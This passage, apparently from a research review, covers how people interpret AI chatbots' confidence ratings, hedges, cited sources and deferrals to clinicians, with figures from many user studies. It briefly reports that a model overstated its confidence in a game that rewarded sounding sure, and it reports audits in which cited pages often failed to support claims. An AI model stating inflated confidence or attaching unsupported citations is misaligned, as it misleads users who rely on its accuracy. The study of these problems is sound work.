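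In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. People's estimates rose with each step, so they understood the wording. But longer explanations also raised the estimates, without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34. An assistant that states a doubt and then explains at length may therefore cancel part of the hedge.

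The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence, so some low-confidence answers came with "I am sure". To see what accurate wording would do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For example, they might keep "not sure" for confidence below 50%, "somewhat sure" for 50% to 80%, and "sure" above that. In these cases both gaps were narrower than with the models' normal explanations, although people's calibration was still generally worse than the model's.

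This was a simulation using data already collected. No one used an assistant whose hedges were consistently honest, so people couldn't learn that the hedges were worth heeding. The benefit in real use might therefore be larger.

Participants also gave their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions, and honest wording did not change how accurate these were. With GPT-3.5, people were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, but would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept it. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not have a better one.

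### What "85% confident" means to people

Designers often add a confidence rating to the screen instead of changing the model's wording. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest study of such ratings and consists of interviews, a survey and an experiment.

They first interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and some said they would use this to decide how much research to do themselves. But they disagreed about what confidence means, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. Suppose a reply contains 20 statements and carries the rating "85% confident". Their interpretations would imply quite different things:

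| Interpretation | What it implies about the reply |
|---|---|
| The chance that the reply is right | About 15 such replies in 100 are wrong |
| The share of the reply that is accurate | About 3 of the 20 statements are false |
| The share that comes from the cited source | About 3 statements have no support in the source |
| The AI has already checked its answer | The user doesn't need to check |

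The last interpretation is the most dangerous. One participant said that if the AI was very confident, she would assume it had double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Even a rating that is well calibrated as a probability could make her check less than she should.

Most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact. Others called percentages vague unless the chatbot explained how it had calculated them. One wanted a percentage for a question about a drug, and said that for his own health he would want it to be 100%. Participants would tolerate a low rating on a correct answer, but several said a high rating on a wrong answer would make them angry or stop them using the system.

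In the survey, researchers asked 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident. The share who called it important was 79% for health, 77% for law, 72% for finance, 59% for everyday questions, and 42% for games and role-play.

About 95% of respondents said they checked chatbots' answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. They most often looked for more information online, read the AI's sources or looked at what other people had written about the topic. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common methods. About 39% gave high stakes as a reason for checking. About 80% had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days, though most of them noticed such answers rarely or only sometimes. These habits are self-reported, and people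 may check less than they say.

### One rating on one screenshot

For the experiment, 5,151 American adults each looked at a screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong medical answer gave a dose five times the usual starting dose.

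The screenshot also showed one of six designs:

- no indicator
- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, among other things, on five-point scales. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

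The table gives the main effects as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. The first figure can be calculated from the published results, and the others are the researchers' own figures.

| What people rated | Comparison | d |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High v. low confidence | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | Right v. wrong answer | 0.16 |
| Trust before the reveal | Small label v. percentage | 0.13 |
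| Trust before the reveal | Source icons v. percentage | 0.16 |
| Trust before the reveal | Gardening v. medical question | 0.25 |
| Trust after the reveal | Right v. wrong answer | 1.94 |

An effect of 0.17 is very small. The average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low one. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw high confidence would have given the higher rating about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With an effect of 1.94, the figure would be about 91%.

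People were also poor at spotting the wrong answers by themselves. Before the reveal, they rated right answers 3.78 for accuracy on average and wrong ones 3.63, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day.

The comparisons between designs need some care because they combine the high and low ratings. A useful design should raise trust when it shows high confidence and lower it when it shows low confidence, and these effects would partly cancel out in the average. Comparing high with low directly is therefore a better measure of whether people paid attention. Warren and colleagues found no significant sign that the gap in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence depended on the design, so there is no reason from this experiment to think that percentages, labels or sentences differ in how well they get people to pay attention.

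Once people learned whether the answer was right, the design no longer had a significant effect on trust. This is unsurprising, since a hint about whether the answer is right adds little by then. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong.

Trust fell slightly more among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator than among those who had seen a low one (0.57 points versus 0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident mistakes more harshly, and that cautious ratings may therefore be safer. But high ratings had also raised trust initially, so if both groups ended up at about the same level, the high-confidence group would have fallen further even if people did not judge confident mistakes more harshly.

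Participants were more sceptical about the medical answers. They rated these answers 3.60 for accuracy, against 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for physics, and trusted them less both before and after the reveal. But they were no better at telling right medical answers from wrong ones, so they were more sceptical of both.

The wording of the replies may also explain part of the difference between topics. Every medical reply included advice to consult a healthcare professional, while the gardening reply described a plant as stylish and easy to care for. With only one question per topic, the experiment can't separate caution about medicine from a response to that advice. Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence indicators had less influence on medical questions, but the gap in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence ratings did not differ significantly between topics.

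The participants had nothing to decide, no link to open and no reason to care whether a stranger's plant survived. The experiment is good evidence that a confidence rating changes first impressions only slightly, but it can't show whether people would check a doubtful answer they needed.

### When doubt leads to better answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four.

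One group saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The table shows how often people's final answers were right. The columns come from separate statistical models, so the last column isn't an exact average of the other two.

| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
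|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about 9 points because people accepted fewer wrong answers. This is evidence that the hedges improved decisions as well as lowering trust. However, the assistant was no more accurate than chance, and the hedges mostly undid the harm it caused. People with no AI did just as well as those who saw the hedges, and they based 93% of their answers on their own internet searches.

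The hedges were also uninformative, because the researchers added them to right and wrong answers alike. They worked because the AI was wrong so often that more caution was bound to help. The same hedges might do harm if the assistant were accurate, and we can roughly estimate when from the study's more detailed results.

Among people who saw first-person hedges, a hedge on a right answer lowered their accuracy by about 4 points, from about 93% to 89%, and a hedge on a wrong answer raised it by about 8 points, from about 44% to 52%. These hedges would therefore raise overall accuracy only if roughly 30% or more of the hedged answers were wrong. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by about 12 points on right answers and raised it by about 15 on wrong ones, so over 40% of the hedged answers would have to be wrong. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of fairly small groups, but they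 support saving hedges for answers with a substantial chance of being wrong.

First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group were still right about 44% of the time, compared with 33% both for people who never saw a hedge and for those who saw impersonal ones. In the language of warning systems, first-person hedges seem to have lowered reliance (trusting an answer that has no warning) as well as prompting compliance (acting on a warning). This helps when the assistant is often wrong, but people could waste time checking correct answers if it is usually right.

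People reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. If 34% is a fair estimate of k, it is almost exactly the one-third at which hedging broke even with declining in the tablets example. A pilot study in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) found a much larger effect, with people opening the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of the others, but it is weak evidence because it had only six participants.

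A newer experiment with almost the same task had less encouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight medical questions each, and again the AI was right on half. Participants could open links in the reply or use a search panel, and the researchers logged both. One group saw no measure of doubt. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole reply, a diagram scoring each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model had generated with the least certainty.

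| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Ran a search | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | no significant change | no significant change | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | no significant change | no significant change | 65% |

None of the displays improved people's answers, though the single score and the diagram made people less confident in their final answers. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram made them check less, perhaps because the checking seemed to be already done. They still searched more often when the AI was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%).

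People's answers were no better. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help, but that should have improved their answers at least a little. A simpler explanation is that people mistake a detailed account of an AI's doubts for evidence, even when it adds none.

The scores may have been part of the problem. The researchers took them from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and deliberately didn't select replies with good scores, since real models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The single score was a number the model gave, the shading used word probabilities, and the diagram added arguments for and against the answer. The results are a reason to be cautious about these particular designs, but they don't show that a more accurate score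 would fail.

An older experiment suggests that the quality of the AI matters a good deal. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people identify what was in 192 blurred images. They made a first choice, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. Some saw only the AI's top answer, and others saw its confidence in all 16 options as shades of green.

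Seeing an AI's confidence raised people's odds of a correct final choice by 14% when the AI was better than people at the task, and lowered them by 23% when it was worse. It made no significant difference when the AI was about as good as people. A person who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the better AI and 64% with the worse one.

The weak AI also had the worst calibration, so its confidence may have misled people. The experiment can't separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy, and people who saw the shades also saw the AI's second and third choices, which might have influenced them. Still, a designer who hasn't measured an assistant's calibration has some reason not to show its confidence.

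Across these experiments, doubt led to better decisions when people could do something useful about it. The pilots could reverse their response, and Kim and colleagues' participants could search, but the people in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Being able to check isn't enough by itself, though. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants had links and a search panel on the same screen as the AI's answer and still did no better.

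### Words, percentages and labels

Designers can show an AI's doubt in words, which fit naturally into a reply, but small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used trivia questions to measure how often people would use an AI's answer after different opening phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People who used the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
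| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few people could have predicted that "quite sure" would be so much stronger than "pretty sure". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the differences between neighbouring phrases may be partly chance. The wide range across all the phrases is more reliable. It also shows how much this task differed from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which people still agreed with 73% of answers that had a first-person hedge. A doubtful trivia answer is easy to reject, but when someone has to choose yes or no on a difficult medical question, a doubtful answer may still be the best one they have.

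It is uncertain whether first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges significantly improved accuracy compared with no hedges and that impersonal ones did not, but the difference between the two kinds, 73% against 68%, was not significant. People more often took the first-person hedge as a sign of the AI's own limits, and the impersonal one as a sign that the question was difficult or the evidence mixed. An assistant could use each where it is true, since "I don't know this drug well" and "studies disagree about this drug" might lead users to check different things.

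Percentages can express finer differences than a few labels can, and they let users with different stakes apply their own cutoffs. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants' initial trust was slightly lower with percentages than with small labels. The ratings were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so lower trust was no worse than higher trust. A percentage needs a short explanation, such as "about 85 in 100 answers with this rating are right", so that users don't think the AI has already checked the answer.

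The stated confidence also has to match how often the model is right. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), when a model stated a confidence of 90% or more, its answers were right 87% of the time if researchers asked it directly, but only 74% of the time in a game that gave it a reason to sound confident.

Labels are quick to read but don't show where the cutoffs are. If "low confidence" covers everything below 70%, an answer with a 65% chance of being right gets the same label as one with a 10% chance. None of these experiments compared how well people decided when given words, percentages or labels, so a designer choosing between them has little evidence to use except a test with the assistant's own users.

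### Do people stop noticing hedges?

A common objection to hedging is that users will learn to ignore it. If an assistant writes "I'm not sure" in most replies, the phrase soon gives them no information. Alarm designers face a similar problem, and some have tried several levels of warning instead of one.

Frequent hedges can also make people less willing to use the assistant. Kim and colleagues' participants rated their willingness to use the AI at 3.25 out of 5 when it never hedged and 2.91 when it used first-person hedges in half its answers. One participant called it too non-committal to trust. The rating was 3.36 with impersonal hedges. If users dislike being told about doubts, a company may be tempted to remove the hedges that work best.

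But the strongest evidence on repeated exposure suggests that people can get better at using stated confidence, at least if they find out whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they saw a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most, with its confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the AI was right, earned one cent for each correct decision and immediately learned the result. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

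The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence related to its accuracy differently in each. In the standard group, the best rule was to accept answers above 50% confidence. The best cutoff was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. In the last group, the confidence scores were reversed, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct decisions, first 10 trials | Correct decisions, last 10 trials |
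|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, people accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end, they had learned that a stated confidence of 70% from this AI was too low to accept its answer, and they accepted only 19% of the wrong ones.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows as p rises. They assume that

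log-odds of the person's belief = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

where b is general trust in the AI and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Such a person treats "50%" as a 65% chance of being right, "90%" as 89% and "10%" as 29%. So before any experience, people tend to give the AI too much credit when it admits doubt.

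After each trial, the person compares the belief with the outcome and adjusts b and w in proportion to the error. Suppose the AI is wrong after stating 90%, and the person learns at a rate of 0.2 (an invented figure). The error is −0.89, so b falls to 0.42 and w to about 0.30. The next time the AI states 90%, the person's belief is only 75%. A single confident mistake can therefore greatly reduce belief in later confident answers, including sound ones.

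About 44% of the people in the group with reversed confidence never learned the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other groups. By the end, their average w was 0.01, so the AI's confidence hardly affected their decisions. They had correctly stopped believing the numbers but hadn't learned how to use them. This supports part of the objection, because people do ignore a signal that misleads them. Most people didn't ignore the AI's confidence when it was merely too high or too low.

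The experiment took about nine minutes, though, and people had to look at the AI's confidence because they had nothing else to use. It shows that people can learn what an AI's confidence numbers mean, but it doesn't test whether they keep reading them when busy. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots flew 28 approaches, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' participants saw 192 images, but the published results compare groups and don't track whether attention faded over the session. Participants in the studies by Villavicencio and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues answered only eight questions, and those in Warren and colleagues' study saw one screenshot.

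None of these studies followed people through weeks of ordinary chatbot use, where the objection matters most and where people rarely get the feedback that let participants learn. An assistant could supply some of that feedback by showing how often its past answers with the same rating were right, but none of these experiments tried this.

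## Do people check the sources an assistant gives them?

An assistant that searches before it answers can show its sources. A user will catch a mistake this way only if she opens the right page, notices that it doesn't support the claim, and changes her mind. Suppose an assistant tells a dog owner to give some tablets with food and links to the leaflet, which says to give them on an empty stomach. If half of owners open the leaflet, half of those find the right line, and half of those then reject the assistant's answer, only one owner in eight avoids the mistake.

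### How often people open a source

The largest record of which sources people open covers Google's AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries with links to sources that appear at the top of many results pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues logged the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025 (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an Overview, and they opened a cited source on about 1% of visits to those pages. If people are no more likely to open a source when the Overview is wrong, they could catch at most about one in a hundred of its mistakes by following its links.

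The 1% is approximate. For *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center reran the searches in April and counted a click only if the person's next page was one of the first three sources in the new Overview. It would have missed clicks on a fourth source or on one that Google had since replaced. But if a link appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the Overview. Even if the true rate were five times as high, people would open no cited source on 95% of visits.

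Some people may have checked the Overview against the ordinary results instead. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an Overview and 15% of visits without one. This gap doesn't prove that Overviews discourage clicking, because the searches that produce them may be easier to answer in a few sentences.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoid that problem with a field experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid the Overviews from a random group. For searches that triggered an Overview, people clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search when it was hidden and 38% fewer, 0.38, when it was visible. (Their later essay in ProMarket puts the drop at 39.8%.) For searches that triggered no Overview, the groups clicked equally often.

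People used to click on search results mainly to get the answer, and many now get it from the summary. Fewer clicks therefore don't necessarily mean less checking, but people do see less of the original pages and are less likely to come across a contradiction by accident.

### What people say and what they do

In Warren and colleagues' survey, about 95% of chatbot users said they checked answers at least some of the time. Click rates could still be very low, since someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say the same.

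In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) compared what people said with what they did. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and links to its sources. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

| Opened a page other than an AI tool | People |
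|---|---|
| On all six questions | 82 |
| On some questions | 54 |
| On no questions | 63 |

When the researchers asked people how they had decided what to trust, 115 said they checked only in certain circumstances, such as when an answer sounded wrong. According to the logs, only 54 people checked some answers and not others, though a few more may have used other AI tools selectively.

Checking only some answers saves effort only if people choose the ones that are likely to be wrong. In this experiment, they were about as likely to open a page when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Their general trust in chatbots was a much better predictor of whether they opened one. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were somewhat more likely to look elsewhere, but this made them reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

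Only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened came from the chatbot's links. People who checked nearly always did their own search, so counting clicks on an assistant's links can badly understate how much people check. An independent search may also be the better test, because the assistant chose the links and might have misread them or missed a page that contradicts its answer.

These participants knew that the extension was recording them, had a search button beside every question and earned a small bonus for accuracy, so they probably checked more than they would at home. The same is probably true of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants, who often clicked links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing, with no decision to make afterwards. People checked only 9.8% of the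 answers that had citations, even under a loose definition of checking, which was holding the mouse over a numbered citation to see the web address.

### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can affect people who never open it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how much they trusted each one. Some saw no references, some saw valid ones, and others saw ones that were broken, irrelevant or invented.

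References raised trust, and faulty ones raised it as much as valid ones. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results. The links therefore encouraged some of them to look further, but not enough to make faulty references less persuasive on average. The effect of references on trust was significant for only three of the nine searches.

The experiment is strong evidence that people seldom notice faulty references, but weaker evidence that references mislead them. The answers were the same whichever references came with them, so a broken link didn't make a true answer false. To measure the harm, researchers would need to test whether more people act on false answers when references are attached.

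Ding and colleagues found a similar effect using a trust rating out of 10. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the extra four citations added almost nothing. Some participants saw random citations taken from answers to other people's questions. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

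People probably didn't notice the random citations. Anyone who didn't hold the mouse over a citation saw only a number in brackets, which looked the same in both groups. If people checked about a tenth of the answers, trust in those answers would have to fall by about 2.7 points to lower the average by 0.27, but the random-citation answers they checked still averaged 7.55. Chance differences between the groups may explain much of the gap, especially since the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as if each came from a different person. Li and Aral's much larger experiment provides better evidence.

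In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and picked the better reply. Across about 12,000 votes, replies with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to assess whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

They then estimated how strongly each kind of citation went with winning, using a model in which

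log-odds of winning = β × standardised difference in the number of citations

with other features of the replies added in the same way. The estimate of β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In an otherwise even contest, one standard step more of either kind gives a reply about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in either direction.

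These are correlations, and replies with many citations may be better in other ways. But a company that trained its model on such votes would risk rewarding irrelevant citations almost as much as useful ones.

A source's reputation can also discourage checking. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) showed German participants AI search results with different sources and warnings, and asked which ones they would verify. People were less inclined to check results that cited highly credible sources, and reminders to verify did not make them more inclined to check. The study measured intentions rather than clicks. Trusting a reputable source is sensible if the claim comes from it, but an assistant can misreport a reputable source as easily as any other.

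### How often do cited pages support the claim?

It is reasonable to trust a citation without checking it if cited pages nearly always support the claims. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had human judges examine replies from four AI search engines for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. The judges found that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and that only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by citations. If 74.5% of citations are sound and failures are independent, a reply with five citations would contain at least one bad one about 77% of the time. A user who opened just one of the five could easily miss it.

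In a later audit of medical answers, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search. Nearly half of its replies contained at least one such statement. GPT-4o is now old, and current models may well do better. An unsupported statement may also be true, since a model can state a fact correctly but cite the wrong page for it.

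A newer audit shows why it isn't enough for a source to support an answer. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. They sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland might check such an answer against a page about the English rules, find that the two matched word for word, and still be misled about the rules in Scotland.

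### Does checking change people's minds?

Liao and Sundar tested whether a checking tool could make people doubt a chatbot's false claims. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the experiment for Penn State University. The 477 participants each put one question to an AI health assistant, which gave false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and came with one of four designs:

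- no way to check
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- an optional button to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same button, which people had to press to continue

People found the more conversational assistant more credible, even when its claims were absurd. The warning icon alone made no difference. Nearly half of the participants pressed an optional button. Trust fell only in this group, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

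That is far above the 1% who open a source in an Overview, probably because the button showed people whether evidence supported the answer, so they didn't have to find a page, read it and judge it for themselves. People who pressed the optional button may also have been more sceptical to begin with. The compulsory button is a fairer test of the tool, since those participants didn't choose to check.

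The assistant in Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* was always wrong, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. The study can therefore show that checking lowers misplaced trust, but not that it helps people tell true answers from false ones.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested true answers as well as false ones. Some of the 560 participants saw a fixed set of search results beside the AI's answer, some did their own searches, and the rest had neither. Both kinds of search led people to rate false answers as less accurate. Only those who did their own searches also rated true answers as more accurate. This suggests that doing their own searches can help people judge both true and false answers, while a ready-made list of results mostly makes them more doubtful. The participants only rated answers, though, so the experiment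 doesn't show whether they would have made better decisions.

Yazan and colleagues did measure people's final answers, and found that those who opened more web pages were no more accurate. One reason may be that the researchers made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading answer in search results, so people who searched could easily find a page that agreed with it. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, but agreement is weak evidence when several pages repeat the same mistake. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues on false news, in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

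Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting other AI tools, but their analysis gives little support for this. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but when they used those tools more than usual on a question, they did no better than on other questions. People who like to consult several AIs may simply be better at this kind of task.

People who discover a bad source may not become warier of the assistant's other answers. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked a random citation trusted that answer no more than one without citations, but their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall.

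### Would quoted passages help?

Quoting the relevant passage next to each claim would save the user from opening a page and searching through it. Few studies have tested this directly. The closest is a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, summarised by Yazan and colleagues, in which people judged whether claims were true with help from either Wikipedia passages or a chatbot's explanation. People using the chatbot were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when the explanation was wrong.

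Passages are therefore most valuable when the assistant makes a mistake, but they take longer to read even when it doesn't. A claim-level link, which leads to the exact lines behind one statement, might save some of that time. It would probably have helped the owner with the leaflet, since she could have read one line about food instead of four pages. But a quotation can mislead if the assistant leaves out the next sentence, which might say that the advice applies only to cats.

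### When sources do more good than harm

One argument for showing sources is that without them, users have no quick way to discover a mistake. Opponents can reply that most users never check the links, which just make every answer more convincing. Both can be true of the same assistant, so whether showing sources helps depends on how many people check them and how much the links raise trust among those who don't.

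Let a be the share of users who would follow a wrong answer without links, and b the extra share whom the links persuade. If a fraction c of all these users check the source and reject the answer, the share who still follow it is (a + b)(1 − c). Links therefore protect people from wrong answers only if

c > b/(a + b)

Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer that 60% of users would follow without links and 66% would follow with links, unless they caught the mistake. The links reduce the number of users misled only if more than one in eleven of that 66%, or about 9%, catch it. If only 1% of them do, about 65% of users follow the wrong answer, compared with 60% without links.

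The extra trust is useful when the answer is right. A right answer that somebody follows could score 1, a wrong one −3, and an answer that nobody follows 0. If 1% of users catch mistakes, links then do more good than harm when the assistant is right more than about 73% of the time. If nobody checked, the cutoff would be 75%, the same as the confidence an assistant needs before answering under this penalty. When so few people check, links work almost entirely by making people more willing to follow the assistant, which helps if the assistant is accurate and people were too sceptical of it before.

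Checking sources can help much more when one short, independent page settles the question and the user has a decision to make. It helps least when a long reply has many citations to reputable sites, or when websites contain the same mistake as the assistant's answer.

A designer can also reduce bad citations without relying on users. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. An assistant could run the same comparison before replying and remove any link that doesn't support its claim. This wouldn't catch pages that are themselves false or outdated, but people could more safely trust a link without opening it, as most do.

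## Do professionals decide well when the AI hands a case back?

An AI that defers passes the case to somebody else, such as a doctor, rather than leaving the user to sort out a doubtful answer, as links and hedges do. People who estimate the value of deferral usually assume that a doctor who reads "the AI has no prediction for this patient" makes the same decision she would have made without the AI.

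A professional might not decide well when the AI hands a case back. The AI's message could make her look harder at the case, or she could take it as a sign that the AI found nothing wrong.

### A simulation with the answer built in

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied an "auditor model", a second model that estimates which of an AI's predictions are likely to be wrong or uncertain and hides them from the doctor. They used records from the emergency departments of two American hospitals. The AI predicted which arriving patients would die or soon need intensive care and, in a separate task, which patients would return within 30 days of going home.

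No doctor took part. The researchers took clinicians' decisions from the records and used rules to work out when the AI would have changed them:

- A clinician always accepts the AI's prediction if the patient is elderly, takes many medicines, has at least five chronic conditions or has a severe complaint.
- For any other patient, there is a 20% chance that the clinician accepts it.
- In either case, the clinician accepts it only if it suggests that the patient is worse off than the clinician thought.
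- If the auditor hides the prediction, the clinician's recorded decision stands.

The rule about hidden predictions is the assumption that needs testing. The table gives the area under the ROC curve at one of the hospitals, with ranges covering three versions of the auditor.

| | Arriving patients | Patients going home |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.868 | 0.814 |
| Clinicians alone | 0.772 | 0.905 |
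| Clinicians see every prediction | 0.796 | 0.814 |
| Auditor hides doubtful predictions | 0.773–0.784 | 0.905–0.914 |

Hiding predictions helped when the clinicians were better than the AI, but lost some of the benefit when the AI was better. For patients going home, one version of the auditor scored exactly the same as the clinicians alone, presumably because it hid nearly every prediction that could have changed a decision. In the simulation, hiding a prediction always restores the recorded decision, so no other result was possible.

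Brown and colleagues varied the 20% figure and got much the same results, but they didn't vary the rule about hidden predictions. They acknowledge that real clinicians might ignore a tool that only sometimes gives predictions, or might come to assume that any prediction it shows must be right. They present the simulation as a cheap way to screen ideas before an expensive trial. That seems reasonable, but the figures for hidden predictions assume that doctors decide as if they had never heard of the AI.

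### "The model defers to you"

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. Most were fully trained doctors, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

Each clinician read nine cases of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem that doctors often misdiagnose. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them, so the clinicians rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a diagnosis, and then chose treatments. The researchers compared these choices with the conclusions of at least four physicians who had reviewed the patient's records.

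The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, an AI scored each disease, and in three of those six, at least one score was usually badly wrong. One group of 125 clinicians saw the bad scores. The other 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of the bad scores, along with the AI's scores for the remaining diseases.

The clinicians in the deferral group first had to pass a knowledge check. They could continue only if they chose the statement that the tool might or might not predict that the patient has the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

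The table covers only the judgements on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | AI's bad score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diseases missed, out of those present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed, out of those absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

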